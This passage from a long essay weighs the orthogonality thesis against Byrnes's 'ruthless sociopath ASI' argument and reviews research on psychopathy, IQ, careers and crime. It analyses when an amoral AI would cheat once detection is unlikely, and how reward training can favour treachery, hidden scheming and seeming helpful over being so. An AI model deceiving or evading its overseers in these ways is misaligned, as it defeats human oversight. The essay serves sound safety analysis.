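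*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives another reason to doubt that intelligence can be separated from values. Any real situation allows far more possible actions than a computer could evaluate, so an intelligent system needs values to determine what is relevant. On this account, language models learn such values from human writing along with their knowledge. Intelligence plausibly requires values of some kind, but they need not be moral ones. For example, a burglar's desire to steal directs his attention to the jewellery and the alarm.

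In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Olle Häggström (2021) agrees with Müller and Cannon that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal. But he argues that it would usually keep that goal, much as Dung's football player doesn't want to start supporting the other team. A paperclip maximiser that wondered whether to preserve ecosystems instead would have to judge both goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and switching would almost always produce fewer.

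The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not give up paperclips for a worthier goal. Häggström replied that if it did, making paperclips would never have been its final goal. Its final goal would have been something more complicated, such as making paperclips until it found a worthier one.

That follows from what he means by a final goal, but it leaves open whether real systems will have goals so simple and fixed. People often have several vague, conflicting goals, and they do change their lives after reflection. Häggström suggests that this flexibility may come from not knowing clearly what we want, and so need not be a sign of greater intelligence. But if AI systems turn out to have similarly vague and conflicting goals, Müller and Cannon are right that reflection could change what they pursue, though not necessarily for the better. For example,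 a robber who thinks hard about his future may take up fraud because it is safer.

Häggström allows some exceptions, in which changing a goal is the best way to serve it. Suppose a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its source code. The captor offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the paperclip maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. Otherwise it will destroy its prisoner and every paperclip it comes across. The paperclip maximiser accepts because this will result in more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) treats such cases as showing that some combinations of intelligence and goals are not compatible with every environment. But the more powerful AI chooses the new goal, and a similar threat might persuade a kind machine to become a paperclip maximiser if that would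 save enough lives.

### Understanding without a motive

Dung gives the same basic answer to Railton and to Müller and Cannon, which is that an agent can have an ability without a motive to use it. Like the professor who ignores his own good advice, a machine might understand morality perfectly and not care. It might also be able to revise its goal but have no reason to. Dung says critics of the orthogonality thesis would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities.

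Müller and Cannon anticipate part of this reply when they ask whether moral insight without moral motivation is possible, whether a superintelligence could lack motivation, and whether it would be dangerous if it did. But an agent that lacks moral motivation can have other motives, as a psychopath who wants money does. They also link the problem to weakness of will, but a weak-willed person wants to do the right thing and fails, while a psychopath may never have wanted to.

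A trust game provides some evidence that people can understand what others expect of them and still care less about disappointing them. Gong, Brazil and colleagues (2019), in *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness*, had 63 people play as the partner who receives money and decides how much to return. Before deciding, each of them guessed how much the other player expected back. People with stronger psychopathic traits showed no sign of understanding these expectations less well. But they said they would feel less guilty if they returned less than they actually did (a correlation of −0.33).

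The evidence that they returned less is weaker. The amount returned correlated with the questionnaire's fearless dominance score (−0.26), but not reliably with the total score. Scores on a second psychopathy questionnaire had no clear relationship with either guilt or the amount returned. Fifty of the participants were women, and none came from a prison. The study gives Dung's distinction some support, but it provides little evidence about people who would count as psychopaths.

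His reply works well against the claim that modelling other minds makes an agent care about them. It is less decisive against the rest of Railton's argument, because infants start out ready to trust and help people as well as able to understand them. If a system had to be disposed to help people in order to learn what they know, that would be the kind of precondition Dung asks for. Trust alone would not be enough, since a spy in a foreign city can rely on strangers for directions and newspapers for train times without wishing anyone well. Railton would have to show that learning also requires helpfulness, and his evidence that toddlers are helpful does not establish that unhelpful toddlers would learn less.

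### Cooperating for gain

An agent may also cooperate only because it benefits from doing so. Railton himself ends by arguing on these grounds that humans seem more valuable to a superintelligence as partners "than as peons or fodder". Whether an amoral agent would agree depends on what it could gain by cheating and what it would risk.

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard way to study this. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both cheat, they get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In a single game, a selfish player does better by cheating, whatever the other player does.

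Now suppose they play repeatedly. The partner cooperates until it catches the agent cheating, and then never cooperates again. The agent wants only points for itself. Its discount factor, *d*, measures how patient it is. If *d* is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81.

Cheating once gains the agent 2 points, because it gets 5 instead of 3. If the partner notices, the agent gets 1 point instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 points each time. Those future losses are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) points today. If the partner always notices, cooperation is at least as good as cheating when

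2*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2, which means *d* ≥ 0.5.

In real life, partners do not notice everything. A customer may be unable to tell whether the dairy has watered down the milk. If the partner has a probability *p* of catching the agent each time it cheats, cooperation pays better only when

*p* × 2*d*/(1 − *d*) > 2, which means *p* > (1 − *d*)/*d*.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the chance of detection must therefore exceed 1/9, or about 11 per cent. The table compares two policies for such an agent, with future points discounted to their present value.

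| Chance that the partner catches each cheat | Always cheat | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 |
| 5% | 37.6 | 30 |
| 1/9 (about 11%) | 30 | 30 |
| 20% | 24.3 | 30 |
| 100% | 14 | 30 |

A patient amoral agent can be a dependable partner as long as someone is checking. With a discount factor of 0.99, even a 2 per cent chance of detection is enough to keep it honest. An equally amoral agent with a discount factor below 0.5 will cheat even when it knows that its partner will notice, so its failures come from impatience.

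Experiments with people suggest that intelligence can encourage this sort of cooperation. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) compared groups that differed in intelligence or personality but were otherwise very similar. Intelligence had a large and lasting positive effect on cooperation, particularly when players had to weigh a short-term gain against a long-term loss. In an earlier version of the research, groups of higher and lower intelligence began by cooperating at similar rates, but the more intelligent groups rose almost to full cooperation while the others declined. In the working-paper version, agreeableness and conscientiousness also increased cooperation, but only temporarily. The more intelligent players may have been no kinder than the others, but better at recognizing which choices would benefit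 them.

People with psychopathic traits do not always make this calculation well. *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games* discusses Linda Mealey's suggestion that primary psychopaths, who lack empathy and guilt, follow a fixed strategy of cheating. This strategy can lose in the long run because cheats get a bad reputation and other people avoid them. In *Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits*, people higher in primary psychopathy offered strangers less money even when the strangers could punish them, though the choices were hypothetical. Results from the prisoner's dilemma are less consistent. *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes an early study in which men with strong psychopathic traits cheated no more than others, and later studies in which people with such traits cooperated less.

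An agent that nobody can detect has no selfish reason to cooperate in this game, however patient it is, because it gets 50 points by always cheating and 30 by being honest. People are not very good at spotting a cheat in advance. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, people who had talked with each other generally could not tell who was going to cheat. An AI system that understood its overseers much better than they understood it might be even harder to catch.

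Detection also does little to deter cheating if nobody can punish the agent. The partner can only threaten to stop cooperating, which is serious for an agent that would then get 1 point a round. But suppose a very capable agent could get 2.8 points a round alone, 0.2 fewer than by cooperating. At a discount factor of 0.9, that future loss is worth 1.8 points today. The agent gains 2 points by cheating, so it would cheat even if it were certain that its partner would notice.

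Greater capability may therefore make an amoral agent more cooperative at first, as it learns to plan ahead, and less cooperative once it can hide what it does or manage without other people. An agent with prosocial motivation could cooperate even if nobody could ever catch it. Each undetected cheat gives the agent 2 points and takes 3 from its partner, so the agent would cooperate if it valued its partner's points at more than two-thirds of its own.

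## The case that motives depend on how a mind is built

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a mind cares about others only if something in the way it is built makes it care. Evolution built this into humans, but the designers of a machine may leave it out, however intelligent the machine is.

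If Byrnes is right, psychopaths are a weak guide to AI, and so are the helpful toddlers in Railton's evidence. A link between ability and moral concern in people would only show how the parts of a human mind work together, and engineers may build AI from different parts. Byrnes is equally wary of reasoning from one kind of AI to another, since the term covers route-finding programs, game players and chatbots. He says that expecting them all to have the same character is like expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals.

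Byrnes uses "ruthless sociopath" to mean an agent that lies, cheats and steals whenever it gains by doing so, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. His earlier post, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), tries to show how the world looks to such an agent. In its example, Ahmed stands in a queue and gets an ice cream after a few minutes. An observer with no social instincts learns that queueing here leads to ice cream, so she will join the queue if she wants some. She may also learn a good deal about what Ahmed wants and believes, but none of this makes her care whether he enjoys himself or whether she fits in. Most people would feel a little sorry for Ahmed if he looked sad, and they find this so natural that they mistake it for part of understanding him. Byrnes points out that hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets are thinking. He draws the same distinction as Dung between understanding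 and caring, and adds a theory of where the caring comes from.

### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes thinks the brain runs on reinforcement learning, in which behaviour that earns a higher score, called reward, becomes more likely. Eating when hungry raises reward, pain lowers it, and there are probably dozens of other innate triggers. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he proposes that a single circuit deep in the brain also produces rewards in response to other people's feelings. What it rewards depends on whether you see the other person as a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

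| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend, or someone you admire | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

Sympathy Reward makes a friend's pleasure feel good and a friend's pain feel bad, even when the friend is far away. Byrnes compares it to the fear of spiders. Shutting your eyes after seeing a big spider doesn't relax you, because your brain reacts to the thought of the spider as well as the sight of it, but thinking about something else does help. Likewise, Sympathy Reward also gives people a reason to ignore suffering, or to decide that the sufferer doesn't matter.

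Byrnes connects Approval Reward to AI in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). Approval Reward makes people feel good when the person they are talking to seems pleased with them, and bad when that person seems displeased. The effect extends to occasions when they only imagine what someone would think, which is why people can take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching.

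Rewarding good behaviour is not enough to produce this result. Suppose a robot's owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices the robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want her to notice, which gives it no reason to follow the rules when she is out of the room. He thinks human reward works differently because it responds to what a person is thinking, so someone planning to cheat can feel bad before he has done anything. The reward functions in published AI research almost always respond to behaviour and its results instead.

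A commenter on the 2026 post doubted that people's care for one another is strong enough to affect their behavior much without other incentives. Byrnes replied with the case of Alice, a retired nurse snowed in with her dying daughter, where nobody will ever know what Alice does. He predicted that more than nine in ten people in her position would comfort the daughter. The commenter answered that parents are a special case, and that many people choose not to look after their own parents. That seems fair, but concern that extends to only some people can still be real.

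Nobody has yet found the neurons that Byrnes's circuit requires, so the details are speculative. The broader claim that people have some innate concern for others is much less speculative. Railton could accept it, since he also thinks infants start out ready to trust and help. They differ over what would happen to a machine that lacked this readiness but grew up among people. Railton's root connection implies that it would learn less well, while Byrnes would expect it to learn well and then use what it knew to manipulate people.

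### Psychopathy as a set of settings

Byrnes thinks psychopaths feel these social rewards very weakly or not at all, possibly because of low physiological arousal. Another account, in a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, reduces much of psychopathy to a weak habit of taking other people's perspectives and a weak response to punishment, two features that an AI agent might share.

Drayton and colleagues tested perspective-taking in 106 men in a high-security prison. Each man looked at a picture of a room containing some dots and a human figure, who sometimes saw fewer dots than the man did. When people have to report how many dots they themselves see, they are usually slower if the figure sees a different number, apparently because they register the figure's view whether they want to or not. Men with higher PCL-R scores showed less of this delay. But when they had to report what the figure saw,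 their own view distracted them as much as it distracted the other men. According to the post, psychopaths can take another person's perspective but do so less automatically. This would allow them to think about a victim's feelings when it helps with a fraud, and not otherwise.

The post's evidence about punishment comes from studies of passive avoidance learning, learning to hold back a response that has been punished. In one such task, psychopaths were as good as other people at learning which numbers on a screen earned points, but they kept choosing numbers that lost points. Since society enforces most of its rules by punishing people who break them, the post suggests that psychopaths may never properly learn those rules.

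The post bases its advice to developers on these two features. It says they should train AI agents to predict how each possible action would affect the people involved, and build those predictions into every decision so that an agent cannot skip them. They should also make sure agents learn from punishment as reliably as from reward. Testing for these features would be harder. One reader pointed out that reaction times probably mean little in a machine, and that an elaborate simulated temptation works only if the machine believes it is real.

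Another reader objected to the word "deficit". Someone who dislikes scary films does not have a deficit in enjoying them, and a psychopath's brain may likewise have a few unusual settings without being broken. The men who lost points may not have cared much about points, or may have found it more fun to keep pressing the button. The difference matters for AI because a malfunction might show up in a machine's other work, while an unusual setting need not.

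Automatic perspective-taking would also not be enough, because the observer in the ice-cream queue could model Ahmed's feelings without caring about them. The post does say that an agent should treat making someone sad as a bad outcome, and most of the agent's moral concern would come from that part of the design. An agent that learned perfectly from punishment might only become very good at avoiding it, as a burglar might start wearing gloves instead of giving up burglary.

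### Why a capable machine might be ruthless

Byrnes's argument about AI starts with systems capable enough to found a company and run it for years, or invent a new field of science, without human help. A system couldn't do these things by acting at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work. Byrnes thinks only two explanations are plausible in practice.

Some systems choose what to do by searching for actions that will bring about certain outcomes. Byrnes calls this consequentialism, though he means a way of choosing actions and not the moral theory. Reinforcement learning and planning programs work like this, and he says they are ruthless unless someone prevents it, because they look for whatever scores highest. In one well-known case, a program playing Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. Harmless-sounding goals can go wrong in the same way. "It's bad to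 lie" can become "it's bad to get caught lying", and a system with the goal of making someone happy may drug him.

The other explanation is imitative learning, in which a system learns to predict and reproduce what people write or do. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and the model then produces the words it predicts. *Foom & Doom 2* stresses how strange this is compared with how people learn. When a person hears someone speak, her brain predicts sounds, but to speak she has to move her tongue and lips, and learning to predict the sounds doesn't automatically teach her to make them. People also copy others because they want to, so a teenager may take up skateboarding if someone he admires does it and avoid it if someone he despises does. A language model needs no such motive to copy people. It therefore picks up their restraint along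 with their skill, since most of them are not ruthless.

Developers also train language models with rewards, but Byrnes thinks this adds little to their abilities. He estimates roughly that an untrained network might produce a correct answer to a difficult proof with a probability of 10<sup>−50</sup>. Learning to predict text might raise that to 0.1 per cent, and reward training might raise it to 30 per cent. Measured in powers of ten, prediction accounts for about 95 per cent of the improvement. But reward training still takes the model from nearly always failing to succeeding almost a third of the time. A small share of the training could also have a large effect on how the model pursues its goals.

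Byrnes himself worries about that last step. Suppose a model is sometimes kind in a way that would last, sometimes kind only until it gets a chance to betray people, and sometimes rude or incoherent. Rewarding kindness removes the rudeness, but it can't separate lasting kindness from the treacherous sort, because the two look the same. Rewarding success at difficult tasks may then favour treachery, because treachery sometimes works better.

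So far, this argument supports trusting imitation, up to a point. Byrnes is pessimistic because he thinks imitation cannot produce superintelligence. Since the Stone Age, people have invented writing, science and industry without a more advanced species to copy. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To match humanity, they would have to develop whole new sciences, each built on the last, and he thinks today's kind of language model could never do this.

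Byrnes thinks keeping notes would not be enough. If a long line of clever people who had never studied linear algebra tried to invent it, each working for an hour and passing notes to the next, none of them would have time to absorb the ideas well enough to add to them. The models in the box would therefore have to keep changing internally as they learned, and they would need some way to choose which new ideas to keep. Mistakes would accumulate if they kept whatever seemed right. If they instead kept what worked, they would be learning from outcomes, and Byrnes thinks this would gradually replace what they had learned from people.

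Byrnes concludes that any superintelligence will work by searching for outcomes. He expects language models to stay dependent on imitation and never become superintelligent, in which case someone will eventually succeed with another method. The other possibility is that someone makes language models superintelligent by having them search for outcomes. In both cases, he thinks the result will be ruthless unless somebody has worked out how to prevent it.

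The sealed box sets such a high standard that a language model could solve a famous open problem and still not meet it, because people had already built the field. Companies may also never need a machine that meets it. One commenter on a later post suggested that safer systems might become good enough to satisfy everyone who wants powerful AI. Byrnes replied, in effect, that machines able to work out anything for themselves would be worth so much money that somebody will build them unless others stop it by force.

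His conclusion is about what happens by default. He thinks a decent machine of this kind is probably possible, because humans are also planners who learn from reward and most of them are not ruthless. He is trying to work out how to build one, but on Liron Shapira's podcast in 2026 he put the chance of doom at about 90 per cent. Nobody yet knows how to write something like Approval Reward into a program, and even if someone did, it might not work in a machine without a human body and childhood. The human version evolved through trial and error across many reward systems over a very long time, and repeating that process with large AI systems would be extremely expensive.

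### What a machine might keep from human text

The premise that construction determines motives can also support a hopeful conclusion, because developers build language models out of human writing. Several commenters on the 2026 post argued that such a model could learn to pursue goals effectively while its goals stayed roughly human. Good scientists and entrepreneurs are very goal-directed, and many would not cheat their customers even if they could. One commenter thought it more than 50 per cent likely that developers could preserve a model's good character by continuing to train for it, and was only somewhat less confident that this would work for superintelligence.

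Another asked how Byrnes knew that his two explanations were the only ones. He replied that people have looked for decades and no other method has worked. He later added a third, hand-written programming, but doubts it could lead to superintelligence. The long search is a reasonable basis for a guess, but not for near-certainty. The first two methods can also be combined. A system that imitated people closely enough would imitate how they pursue goals, including their scruples.

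Byrnes doubts that a model learns this much from imitating people. If a model read the diaries of a thousand people learning category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, he thinks it would learn category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to master a subject that nobody had yet invented. If further training gave it that ability, he expects the kindness it got from human text to be "diluted away".

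Dilution is a real possibility, but it depends on what the further training contains. Suppose the original text counts as one unit of training and is followed by 99 units that reward only results. The text then makes up 1 per cent of the total, and its share keeps shrinking as that training continues. If a tenth of the later training is devoted to good character, however, the text and character training together make up about 11 per cent, and their share never falls below a tenth. That may not be enough, because a tenth of the training need not have a tenth of the influence. People seem to get a similar mix. They learn from results all their lives, but on Byrnes's own theory they also keep receiving rewards for sympathy and approval.

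He would answer that character training rewards a model for seeming good to whoever grades it, so "be helpful" becomes "come across as helpful". *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* adds that this later training is very unlike how a person learns, which is a reason not to expect a model's character to develop as a person's would.

One commenter replied that evolution also selected people for seeming to be good allies, and the result was real concern for others. People are fairly good at reading each other and keeping up a pretence is hard, so anyone who only pretended to love his friends would probably end up with fewer of them. An AI system's overseers would have further advantages, since they could watch everything it did, look inside it and rerun the same situation with small changes.

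Byrnes thinks lying is tiring mainly for people who feel bad about it. Keeping two stories straight is not hard in itself, since anyone can discuss a television character and then the actor who plays him. He also thinks a clever AI would recognise a test, and that training it against signs of scheming would teach it to hide them. Most importantly, he says, evolution selected among reward systems, whereas engineers normally write the reward and leave it fixed. This is a good reason not to expect machines to acquire a conscience in the way people did. That argument is weaker for a language model, which has already learned a good deal of human behaviour before reward training begins.

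Byrnes concedes some of this in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (2026). The debate is between Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to turn against people unless someone makes a technical breakthrough, and most researchers who work on language models, who think present methods might be enough. Byrnes points out that no one can be sure of disaster without ruling out every possible remedy. Developers could stop accidentally rewarding models for cheating, limit training that rewards only results, or pay conscientious experts to spend hours judging each answer. He has no strong opinion on whether such measures would keep future language models safe. He also rejects the idea that today's models, trained as they are now, might reach some threshold and reason their way into betrayal.

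Byrnes complains that many researchers on language models expect the models to go on discovering things without human help, but do not say what will separate the right discoveries from the wrong ones. He thinks anything that did so would act as an objective, and that a model would become ruthless in pursuing it. The gap is real, but the claim about ruthlessness needs more support. A model can learn to write correct proofs by having its proofs checked, and it is not obvious why this should make it stop caring about people. It would have a reason to cheat only if cheating could sometimes get a bad proof past the checker, or if it came to want more computers to work on.

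Even a model that kept its human motives might not be safe, since soldiers who love their families have burned villages. Byrnes's table includes rewards for hurting enemies, and he agrees that an AI could be callous towards people without being a sociopath.

Byrnes has described three results that would make him doubt his view. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a system from scratch, without imitation, only on rewards for correct results, and the system was not psychopathic. He would probably be confused if reward training changed a language model so much that its written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language, yet it still behaved decently. He might be confused if reward training gave models abilities that were astronomically unlikely to appear after imitation alone, without making them ruthless.

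## Intelligence and worldly success among psychopaths

Byrnes may be right that humans are a poor guide to machines, but the existence proof still requires at least one psychopath who is good at getting what he wants. Cleckley thought there were many. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* (Bate, Boduszek and colleagues, 2014) quotes his view that the psychopath is "usually more clever than the average person", whether judged by test scores or by conversation. Novelists and film-makers took up the idea, most famously in Hannibal Lecter.

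Psychologists are now sceptical of Cleckley's link between psychopathy and intelligence. Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits*, call his patients unrepresentative. Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, thinks Cleckley mostly had in mind people who sounded intellectual, whether or not they were intelligent.

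### Intelligence tests

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) found no reliable link between psychopathy and intelligence. The paper considers two reasons to expect one: clever people may find it easier to get away with treating others badly (the "evil genius" hypothesis), or people who can't succeed by ability may turn to manipulation instead (the "compensatory" hypothesis). It pooled 48 samples with 10,313 people, leaving out prisoners, psychiatric patients and young children. It also found no reliable link between intelligence and narcissism or Machiavellianism, which psychologists group with psychopathy as the Dark Triad. The average correlations for the three traits were between −0.05 and 0.03.

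Later reviews included prisoners and found a very slight negative correlation between psychopathy and IQ. Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, pooled 94 studies, some on related diagnoses, covering 46,784 people, and found a correlation of −0.07. Michels found −0.075 among 34,253 people, though the two reviews overlap. With a correlation of that size, psychopathy accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation in IQ.

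The total score does not show differences between traits. Factor 1 and Factor 2 each divide into two smaller groups of traits, called facets. The table gives the correlations with IQ that Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found for the PCL-R and similar measures.

| Traits | Correlation with IQ | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 as a whole | 0.01 | 73 |
| Interpersonal facet (charm, grandiosity, manipulation) | 0.14 | 11 |
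| Affective facet (callousness, lack of remorse) | −0.16 | 12 |
| Factor 2 as a whole | −0.09 | 59 |
| Lifestyle facet (impulsiveness, irresponsibility) | −0.05 | 11 |
| Antisocial facet (delinquency, crime) | −0.12 | 6 |

The figures for Factor 1 as a whole and for the lifestyle and antisocial facets are not reliably different from zero. Within Factor 1, charming people scored slightly above average and callous people slightly below. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues think the charm may explain why Cleckley found his patients so bright. The link between charm and intelligence is uncertain, however, since neither Michels nor Kavish and colleagues found it.

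Callousness matters more for the comparison with AI, because a charming person, or even a habitual liar, can still care about others. The correlation of −0.16 is therefore some evidence for weak convergence. Kavish and colleagues found something similar in a study that had followed boys from a working-class part of London since the age of eight. The boys took a vocabulary test and a test of abstract patterns, and forty years later researchers rated 292 of them with the screening version of the PCL-R. Boys who had done worse on the tests grew up slightly more callous, as well as more impulsive and antisocial. The tests came first, so years in prison as an adult cannot have lowered the scores. Allowing for the father's occupation made little difference, though something else in early childhood might explain both the lower scores and the later traits.

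Results vary a good deal between samples. Clearer Thinking, a psychology website, found that people with higher IQs scored lower on most aversive traits, though not on Machiavellianism. But *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* (Colom and Shih Ma, 2024) reports that among 299 Spanish university students, those who were more agreeable did worse on ability tests (a correlation of −0.24). *Researchers studied psychopathy and mind-reading ability. One result was particularly surprising* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which more callous adults were better at interpreting social situations.

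Suppose callousness and IQ both follow a bell curve, and the true correlation between them is −0.16. About 2.3 per cent of all people would be at least two standard deviations more callous than average (a standard deviation measures spread, and is 15 points on an IQ test). Among people with an IQ of 130, about 0.9 per cent would be that callous. This is less than half the overall rate, but a city with 20,000 people of that IQ would still have nearly 200 who were extremely callous.

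The same method gives a rough estimate of how many psychopaths are clever. About 16 per cent of all adults have an IQ above 115. With a correlation of −0.07 between psychopathy and IQ, about 12 per cent of psychopaths would. Sanz-García and colleagues' lower estimate is that 1.2 per cent of adults are psychopaths, so roughly one adult in 700 would be a psychopath with an IQ above 115.

That is more than enough for the existence proof if a high IQ is a fair sign of competence. It gives little support to weak convergence within the human range, because IQ is almost unrelated to whether someone is a psychopath and only weakly related to how callous he is.

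It is even weaker evidence about minds far beyond the human range. Children grow steadily between the ages of four and fourteen, but extending that trend would predict a forty-year-old about three metres tall. A weak link between intelligence and kindness could likewise disappear at higher levels of ability, or become much stronger.

### Prisoners

Much of this research studied prisoners, who may not be representative of psychopaths in general. Suppose that half of a group of 1,000 psychopaths are impulsive, and that courts imprison 40 per cent of the impulsive ones but only 5 per cent of the rest. Prisons would then hold 200 impulsive psychopaths and 25 others. A psychologist who studied only prisoners would find that 89 per cent of psychopaths were impulsive, and she might conclude that callousness and poor self-control go together. Her sample would leave out the psychopaths outside prison,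 of whom 300 are impulsive and 475 are not.

She could also underestimate their intelligence. If the impulsive psychopaths had an average IQ of 92 and the others 104, the true average would be 98, but the prisoners would average about 93.

This bias seems to have little effect on the correlation with IQ. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of −0.08 in prisons and similar institutions and −0.06 in the community, which is not a reliable difference. One possible reason is that researchers often compare psychopathic inmates with other inmates, who may also be there partly because of poor judgement. If ordinary offenders mostly go to prison because they are bad at avoiding arrest, psychopaths might even seem intelligent by comparison.

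A link can also be hard to detect when the people in a sample are very similar. Michels obtained the original data from seven studies of 966 people in total. The correlation between psychopathy and IQ was around −0.1 in most of the separate studies, but −0.32 when Michels combined them. Each study may have covered too narrow a range of people to reveal the full link. Alternatively, the groups with more psychopathy may have had lower average IQs for unrelated reasons, such as poorer schooling. Michels puts more trust in the much larger meta-analysis, which seems reasonable.

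O'Boyle and colleagues wondered whether moderate callousness might go with above-average intelligence, even if high callousness did not. Michels tested for such curved relationships in the combined data, and they fitted hardly any better than a straight line. But the people in those seven studies had an average PCL-R score of 25 and an average IQ of 93, so probably few of them were both callous and highly intelligent.

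Choosing research subjects by their conduct can distort findings about other abilities too. In *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, Campos, Pasion and colleagues pooled research on 142,692 people. Antisocial groups were clearly worse than others at understanding what people think and feel (a difference of 0.43 standard deviations), but only slightly worse at sharing those feelings (0.11). Researchers who recruit psychopaths through the courts may therefore find that they understand people poorly and blame their callousness, when the same weakness is common among offenders generally.

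### Careers, leadership and investment

Careers may be a better test of competence than IQ, because a high IQ is not much use to someone who can't keep a job. In *Dangerously Intelligent*, Silverio, Lyons and Burton (2023) describe earlier research in which impulsive traits are associated with crime and poor careers, while callous traits are either associated with success or make no difference. Michels sees no convincing evidence that people with Dark Triad traits get ahead. Both views could be partly right, because researchers have measured success in very different ways.

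In *Corporate Psychopathy* (2010), Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare used the PCL-R to assess 203 people whom companies had chosen for management development programmes. About 4 per cent scored 30 or more, the usual cut-off for psychopathy. In the companies' own assessments, people with more psychopathic traits got better ratings for charisma, creativity, strategic thinking and communication, but worse ratings for teamwork, management skills and accomplishments.

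The few who reached 30 are probably the nearest thing to documented successful psychopaths. They were not purely cold and calculating, since nobody can reach 30 on Factor 1 traits alone, but their employers still saw promise in them. Whether they were competent depends on what they wanted. A manager who gets promoted for work he leaves to his colleagues is bad for the company, but he may be very good at serving his own ends, which is all instrumental rationality requires.

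Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé found a similar pattern in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019), a meta-analysis of 92 samples that used various measures of psychopathy. People with more psychopathic traits were slightly more likely to become leaders, but slightly less effective in the role.

Investment returns are a more objective measure of success than colleagues' opinions. Leanne ten Brinke, Aimee Kish and Dacher Keltner, in *Hedge Fund Managers With Psychopathic Tendencies Make for Worse Investors* (2018), compared signs of psychopathy in 101 managers' nonverbal behaviour during interviews with their financial returns from 2005 to 2015. Managers who seemed more psychopathic earned lower returns. However, expressions and gestures are a crude guide to character, and managers may still get rich from funds that disappoint their clients.

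These studies began with people who already had good jobs, so they missed anyone whose callousness had ended a career early. Cameron Anderson and colleagues avoided this problem in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work* (2020). They compared personality measures taken before people started their careers with how much power those people had at work about 14 years later. Disagreeable people had no more or less power than others. Their aggressive behaviour helped them about as much as their lack of generosity held them back.

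Research on successful people has the opposite problem to research on prisoners, because its high scorers may be only mildly callous. The most ruthless person in an office may not be very ruthless by general standards, since employers will have turned away or sacked many people who were worse. Many disagreeable people are merely blunt. Studies of students have the same problem. Bate and colleagues gave 50 undergraduates a questionnaire on selfish, uncaring and manipulative attitudes, and the average answer was on the "disagree" side of the scale. They found no reliable link between these attitudes and intelligence, but they could easily have missed one in such a small and mild group.

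The most useful person to study would be extremely callous, careful and successful, but he has little reason to volunteer.

### Crime and prudence

People with higher IQs commit fewer crimes on average. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues cite research that links low intelligence to delinquency, longer criminal careers and violence in prison, and a 2016 meta-analysis in which higher intelligence protected against offending. A supporter of weak convergence could take this as a sign that intelligence makes people more decent. The small negative correlation between IQ and callousness suggests that motives may play some part in this pattern.

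But intelligence could also reduce crime by making people more prudent, even if they don't care about their victims. A clever person can more easily foresee arrest, and he often has a better job to lose. He may also be harder to catch. If two groups each commit 1,000 burglaries, and the police solve 100 of one group's and 50 of the other's, the second group will look half as criminal in the official records.

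Psychopaths offer a way to test these explanations. If intelligence reduces crime by strengthening people's concern for others, it should make little difference among psychopaths, who have almost no such concern. If it does so by making people more prudent, intelligent psychopaths should commit fewer crimes than other psychopaths, or at least fewer reckless ones.

Some results fit the prudence explanation. Bate and colleagues describe a study by Heilbrun in which psychopathic offenders with higher IQs had committed fewer violent and impulsive offences than those with lower IQs. Beggs and Grace studied men who had molested children and found that those with high psychopathy scores and relatively low intelligence were more than four times as likely as the others to commit another sexual offence.

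Other results do not fit it. Johansson and Kerr found that psychopaths with higher verbal intelligence had started committing crimes earlier, whereas other criminals with higher verbal intelligence had started later. Walsh and others found that intelligence did not affect the link between psychopathy and violence. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues cite one study in which more intelligent psychopathic people committed more violent offences, and another in which intelligence was unrelated to their offending.

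Part of the difficulty is that prudence does not always favour obeying the law. Intelligence makes it easier to foresee arrest, but it also makes fraud more profitable and easier to hide, so it could either discourage or encourage crime in someone who doesn't mind hurting people. Johansson and Kerr's result would make sense if intelligence mainly helps people get what they already want. Most people want to stay on good terms with others, but a psychopath may not. With so many conflicting findings, though, this explanation is only a guess.

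## How well psychopaths pursue their own ends

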